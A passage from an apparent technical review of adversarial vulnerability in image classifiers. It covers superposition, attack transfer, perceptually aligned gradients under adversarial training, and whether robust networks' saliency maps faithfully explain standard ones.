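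$$E^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

This is the input gradient of the difference between the two logits, and the formula holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. Superposition matters because training made the direction in which $E$ stores each class's evidence match the direction from which the network reads that class. An attack therefore changes the inputs for class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_b - w_a)$, even when $c$ is neither the original class nor the target.

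In one of their examples, three classes share two dimensions, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $w_3 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 lowers the evidence for class 1 by one unit, raises the evidence for class 2 by one unit, and lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 units. The change for class 3 is the largest, although the evidence for class 3 is irrelevant to whether class 1 or class 2 has the larger sum. If $w_3$ were $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the attack would not change the evidence for class 3.

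Perturbations found by PGD closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is not very surprising, because PGD follows gradients and the network is linear. Attacks without access to gradients matched less well. For 90 classes, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs reached 0.79, and one based on random search reached 0.55.

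Removing the superposition is a stronger test. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, training produced directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Accuracy under attack was 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions but 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions, so the number of classes alone does not explain the vulnerability.

The same account explains transfer. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, and so leaves the best attack unchanged. Networks should therefore share attacks if they arrange their features in the same way up to a rotation. Stevinson and colleagues controlled this through correlations in the training data:

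| Correlations between classes in the data | Arrangement in separately trained networks | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Varies widely | 5% |
| Classes linked in pairs | Partly shared | 33% |
| Classes linked in a ring | Nearly identical | 98% |

### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the last layer of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the perturbation changed the logits of classes other than the original and the target. They then correlated these changes with $w_c \cdot (w_b - w_a)$, computed from the weights. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions.

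| Dimensions for 10 classes | Overlap | Correlation | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is strongest in the narrowest layer, as the theory predicts, but this is partly a result of the set-up. When the layer has only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten logits, so an attack can hardly raise one logit without moving the others in a fixed pattern.

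The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that overlap in this layer is the main cause of vulnerability. Overlap fell to a fifth of its original level, yet accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues argue that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of a weak network, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened. That is reasonable, but the figures also suggest that the widest networks had some other weakness, possibly superposition in earlier layers.

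Their explanation of transfer also needs more testing on photographs. Transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had similar arrangements of class directions from one run to the next, with "cat" near "dog". When the team started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the directions were almost evenly spaced, and their order varied between runs. If the last layer's arrangement determines how well attacks transfer, they should transfer poorly between the pretrained networks.

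### Learning from mislabelled examples

Gorton and Lewis did not test their suggestion that interfering combinations of useful circuits explain why networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples.

The layer with 401 features shows how this could work. Suppose the target feature indicates "cat". Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its effect on the reading, which is 1 for the cat feature and 0.05 or −0.05 for each of the others. If a simple linear model were trained on such perturbations, and the rest of the image content were unrelated to the labels, it would learn weights in the same proportions. On a real photograph of a cat with five unrelated features also present, the cat feature contributes 1 and the other five contribute at most 0.25 in total, so the new model correctly identifies the cat.

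The new model succeeds because the perturbation includes some genuine evidence of a cat. If the attack changed only the 400 other features, the model would learn nothing reliable about real cats. Superposition is therefore consistent with both the original result and Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, which might exploit an arrangement of features specific to one network. But it doesn't predict how much useful evidence a perturbation will contain, or explain why that evidence can outweigh the visible content when the labels follow a fixed rule.

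### A rival explanation or a mechanism?

Stevinson and colleagues show experimentally that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, at least in small networks, but they say they have not shown that it is necessary. It isn't necessary, because the linear classifier for the artificial dataset with 10,000 weak inputs is vulnerable even though it compresses nothing.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the perturbation budget, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how the network represents the feature, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about whether wider layers make a network more robust. Extra dimensions removed the vulnerability in the block-sum task, where the attack had exploited evidence irrelevant to the choice between two classes. But no amount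 of width would protect an accurate classifier on the dataset with 10,000 weak inputs.

Both mechanisms could operate in the same network. If photographs contain many faint patterns that help to predict the label, a network can predict better by storing more features than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference would give an attacker more ways to change the output. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for this connection in the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinarily trained networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

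In this model, adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops representing its non-robust features. This result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take, so the network could hardly preserve those features under attack. The task was also to reconstruct the input, with no labels to predict, so the weak features were not "useful" as Ilyas and colleagues defined the term.

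## What adversarial training does to input gradients

Adversarial training also visibly changes the input gradient. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks but followed the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones, even though the team only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values. Researchers call the gradients of the adversarially trained networks perceptually aligned.

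The difference between standard and adversarially trained networks is clearer when attacks can make much larger changes than those used in training. On the reduced ImageNet, Tsipras and colleagues allowed an $\ell_2$ change of 40, compared with 1 in training. Attacking a standard network produced a noisy copy of the original photograph, while attacking an adversarially trained network often produced a picture that looked like another class. The team argues that people ignore small perturbations, so a network that learns to ignore them becomes more like human vision, but this doesn't explain why the remaining gradient should trace edges.

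Adversarial training also shrinks the gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the gradients of robust networks resemble the image and are much smaller than those of vulnerable networks. A saliency map does not show this change in size because it is scaled to its own brightest pixel.

Adversarial training also changes networks' predictions, apparently by shifting their reliance from texture towards outlines, in keeping with the maps. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a standard one on ImageNet photographs whose textures they had replaced while keeping the outlines. The adversarially trained network classified 11.1% correctly and the standard one 6.9%, although the standard network was better on ordinary photographs (75.8% against 71.5%)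 and on photographs with reversed colours (32.4% against 23.3%).

### Turning towards the other class

Ilyas and colleagues offer an explanation based on their model of two normally distributed classes. The standard classifier's gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, while the line between the class means points along $\mu$. A gradient along that line would make sense to people, since following it turns an average member of one class into an average member of the other. Robust training replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma_r$, whose variances are closer to equal, which turns the gradient towards the line. The table shows this effect in the earlier example with two inputs, whose standard deviations are 1 and 0.1.

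| Training budget | Angle between gradient and line | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71° | 99.92% |
| 0.06 | 68° | 99.83% |
| 0.29 | 52° | 95.8% |

Theorem 3 in their paper concerns the largest angle that any choice of class means could produce, and shows that this angle can be smaller for the robust classifier. If $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, the cosine of that angle is

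$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1 + \kappa}$$

In the example, $\kappa$ is 100 for the standard classifier, so the largest angle is 79°. Robust training raises small variances by a larger factor than large ones. At a budget of 0.29, it lowers $\kappa$ to 8.7 and the largest angle to 53°.

However, a linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, whereas the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks trace the particular object in each photograph. The theorem explains why a gradient might point in a more meaningful direction, but not why it should match the object in each image.

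### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, relate the gradient to the image itself. For a linear score $w \cdot x$, the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Etmann and colleagues call this quantity the alignment. An image (3, 4) lies at distance 5 from the boundary if the weights are (3, 4), but only 0.9 if they are (4, −2). For an image of a given size, greater robustness therefore requires a gradient that looks more like the image or its negative.

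The same holds, to first order, for a rectifier network without biases (the constants that each layer adds). In that case the relevant gradient is that of the difference between the top logit and its closest rival. Biases weaken the link. If $g$ is that gradient and $\beta$ is the biases' contribution to the difference, then

$$\text{estimated distance} \;\le\; \text{alignment} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

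A network can therefore be robust without alignment if the last term is large.

Etmann and colleagues tested the link between alignment and distance to the boundary by training networks with increasingly heavy penalties on the size of the loss gradient. As the median distance grew, the median alignment rose on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Across images within a single network, the two quantities were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The dot product between an ImageNet photograph and its gradient also had a median near zero, so the gradient resembled the photograph's negative about as often as the photograph. Distance to the boundary may help explain the average trend, but not why a particular photograph gets a clear map.

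### Removing a faint mixture from each neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, look for the change in individual neurons. In their model, an image is the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise:

$$x = \sum_j z_j M_j + \xi$$

The patterns $M_j$ are at right angles to one another, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training gives a two-layer network's neurons a small amount of a "dense mixture" of nearly all the patterns, in addition to the few each neuron mainly detects.

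Suppose there are 10,000 patterns of length 1. Each image contains about 100 of them, at strengths near 0.1 or −0.1, and the label is the sign of the sum of these strengths. The network has one neuron per pattern, with weight 1 on its own pattern and 0.002 on every other. Each neuron outputs zero if its input is within 0.05 of zero, and otherwise outputs its input moved 0.05 closer to zero. On an ordinary image, the other patterns add at most about 0.02 to the size of a neuron's input, so a neuron outputs zero when its own pattern is absent.

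An attacker adds 0.0025 of every pattern, a change of $\ell_2$ length 0.25. This raises every neuron's input by 0.0525, which switches on the silent neurons and moves the network's output by about 30, while the output on ordinary images is typically around 0.5 in size. If the neurons had no mixtures, the same attack would move the output by only 0.25.

The gradient in this example is the sum of the weights of the roughly 100 active neurons. The neurons' own patterns are at right angles to each other, so their sum has a length of about 10. Each neuron's mixture is only a fifth as long as its own pattern, but the mixtures are nearly identical, so their sum has a length of about 20. The saliency map would therefore consist mostly of a blend of all 10,000 patterns, which would probably look like noise.

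That blend also meets Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful non-robust feature, because its dot product with an image is the total that determines the label. In the theory, though, adversarial training removes most of the mixtures and the network still classifies almost every ordinary input correctly. A noisy map can therefore show a direction that predicts the label, even though removing that direction from the network would barely reduce its accuracy.

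Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for purification in real networks. They took networks already trained the standard way on CIFAR-10, continued with adversarial training, and found that most neurons' weights kept roughly the same direction. But their ResNet-34's accuracy on ordinary images fell from above 80% to somewhat above 65%, so some of what adversarial training removed was probably useful.

### Directions in which photographs do not vary

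A fourth account, like that of Shamir and colleagues, places photographs on a curved sheet. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, split random noise $u$ into a part along the sheet and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. They call a network off-manifold robust if $u_{\text{off}}$ accounts for little of the change in output. For very small noise, the first-order approximation gives

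$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(f(x + u) - f(x))^2} \;\to\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

If the gradient has length 3 along the sheet and 4 off it, the ratio is 16/25, or 0.64. If training reduces the off-sheet part to 1, the ratio falls to 0.1. The theorem is close to a restatement, since it equates insensitivity to off-sheet noise with a gradient that lies along the sheet. It is harder to explain why robust training, which penalizes sensitivity in every direction, should shrink the off-sheet part more than the part along the sheet.

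Srinivas and colleagues argue from a penalty on the squared gradient, which splits into two terms:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

Shrinking the first gradient term conflicts with fitting the labels, because the output has to change between a cat and a dog. Shrinking the second does not affect the fit, because no training image lies off the sheet. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is not rigorous. It also proves that the best possible classifier has gradients only along directions that carry information about the label, so its gradient map would leave out a background independent of the class.

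They tested the account by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training at many strengths, using an autoencoder to estimate the sheet. As the strength increased, the models first became less sensitive to image changes off the sheet, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed roughly constant. With stronger training, sensitivity along the sheet fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. They measured how readable the gradients were by comparing them with the directions in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical. By this measure, readability peaked at intermediate strengths and then declined.

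The autoencoder is a weak point here, as it was in the tests of Shamir and colleagues, because faint but predictive detail may count as off-sheet. The sheet may also fit robust networks less well than the account suggests. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions in which photographs vary with those in which the images a network perceives as one class vary. The two sets of directions matched about as well as chance for standard networks, and only slightly better for even the most robust ones.

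### From readable gradients back to robustness

If readable gradients come from robustness in general, they should also appear without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x + \eta)]$$

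Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to $\ell_2$ changes up to a size that depends on the image. Researchers smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on noisy photographs, then changed images by up to 40 in the $\ell_2$ norm to raise the score of a chosen class. The results looked like the chosen class but often lacked overall coherence. One picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. The evidence is purely visual, but it shows that adversarial training is not the only source of the effect. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a possible reason, which is that the loss for training on noisy images contains a hidden objective that aligns gradients.

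Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the opposite direction. They trained networks for readable gradients, using no perturbed images, and then measured robustness. Their loss adds a penalty to the cross-entropy $L$ for every class $t$:

$$L + \lambda \sum_t \big( 1 - \cos(\nabla_x f_t(x),\, g_t(x)) \big)$$

The target $g_t(x)$ is a direction that should make $x$ look more like class $t$. In the simplest version, $g_t(x) = r_t - x$, where $r_t$ is one arbitrary training image from class $t$. In the most elaborate version, a diffusion model supplies the direction. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a strong set of attacks.

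| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Heavier penalties made the gradients more readable and the networks more robust. Ganz and colleagues conclude that each property promotes the other. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) had already used input gradients to transfer robustness from one network to another.

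The single-image result suggests another explanation, that gradients which vary smoothly between images might protect a network whether or not people find them meaningful. The direction $r_t - x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - r_t\|^2$, a score that falls smoothly with distance from a template. A network whose gradients match this direction at every training image can't easily have gradients that change sharply between similar images. Training towards equally smooth directions that look like nothing in particular would be a useful control.

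Broader resemblance to human vision has no simple relation to robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared a large and varied set of vision models and concluded that different forms of alignment with human perception play different roles in robustness.

### The price of a readable map

Networks with readable gradients are usually less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues measured this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, where their standard network reached 92.20%. The table shows the effect of training against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes. The attacks used to test each network were the same size as those used to train it.

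| Budget | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, attacked | Standard, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 91.77% | 84.70% | 45.60% |
| 80/255 | 88.38% | 68.69% | 8.80% |
| 320/255 | 75.75% | 39.76% | 3.30% |

Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 79.57%. But when there are few training images, adversarial training can raise this accuracy, especially on MNIST. The diffusion-model gradients of Ganz and colleagues also raised a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.51% to 85.75%, perhaps because that architecture overfits small datasets.

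Training with the smallest budget in the table lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and Ganz and colleagues cite earlier work that found readable gradients in networks trained with small budgets. Adversarial training can apparently remove much of the noise with little loss of accuracy. This favours the view that the noise consists largely of slopes the network doesn't need, but the robust network may have learned to use other features instead.

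Readable gradients can also reveal private information. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a network's gradients to reconstruct the faces of people in its training photographs. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust face-recognition networks generally had more recognizable gradients. The gradients of adversarially trained networks traced the eyes, nose and mouth.

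### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

An input gradient is the exact derivative of its network, whether it looks like a dog or like static. An adversarially trained network's gradient therefore accurately measures that network's sensitivity, but it may reveal little about a standard network trained on the same photographs. In the dataset with 10,000 weak inputs, for example, the adversarially trained classifier's gradient shows only the strong input. Using it to explain the standard classifier would leave out nearly everything that classifier relied on.

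Smoothing a standard network's map raises the same problem. SmoothGrad averages $\nabla f$ over noisy copies of the image. Apart from sampling error, this average is the exact gradient of a different classifier, the smoothed $\hat f$. It explains the original only if the two classify images in the same way, and they may not, because the original may use faint patterns that the noise obscures. Ilyas and colleagues raised the same concern.

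There is also a good case that much of the noise is irrelevant. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a network's gradients can change arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same, and in the model of Allen-Zhu and Li, most of the gradient can come from a mixture that the network doesn't need. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the first result as a reason to guide image generation with a robust classifier, arguing that adversarial training makes gradients resistant to arbitrary manipulation. This claim is too strong for the gradient of a single logit, because adding the same function to every logit can change that gradient without changing the predictions or the adversarial training loss.

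In the BlockMNIST experiment of Shah and colleagues, the cleaner maps of the adversarially trained networks were a better guide to what a network relied on, since they highlighted only the digit. But Shah and colleagues did not add a faint, predictive pattern to the images, so the experiment could not reveal the opposite error, which is to take a clean map from a network that has stopped using such a pattern as an explanation of a network that still uses it.

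On photographs, the noise in a standard network's gradient map probably contains both derivatives that reflect useful signal and derivatives that reflect almost none. Perturbations in the fixed-rule experiment carried useful signal, but Nakkiran found others that carry almost none. Neither the size of a derivative nor the look of the map shows which kind it is.

Recent tools for explaining classifiers use robust networks to avoid unreadable results. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision, and measures the size of each change with adversarially trained ImageNet networks. This steers the search towards changes that people can recognize and away from brittle ones. If the classifier relies on brittle features, the search will tend to miss the changes that most affect its decisions.
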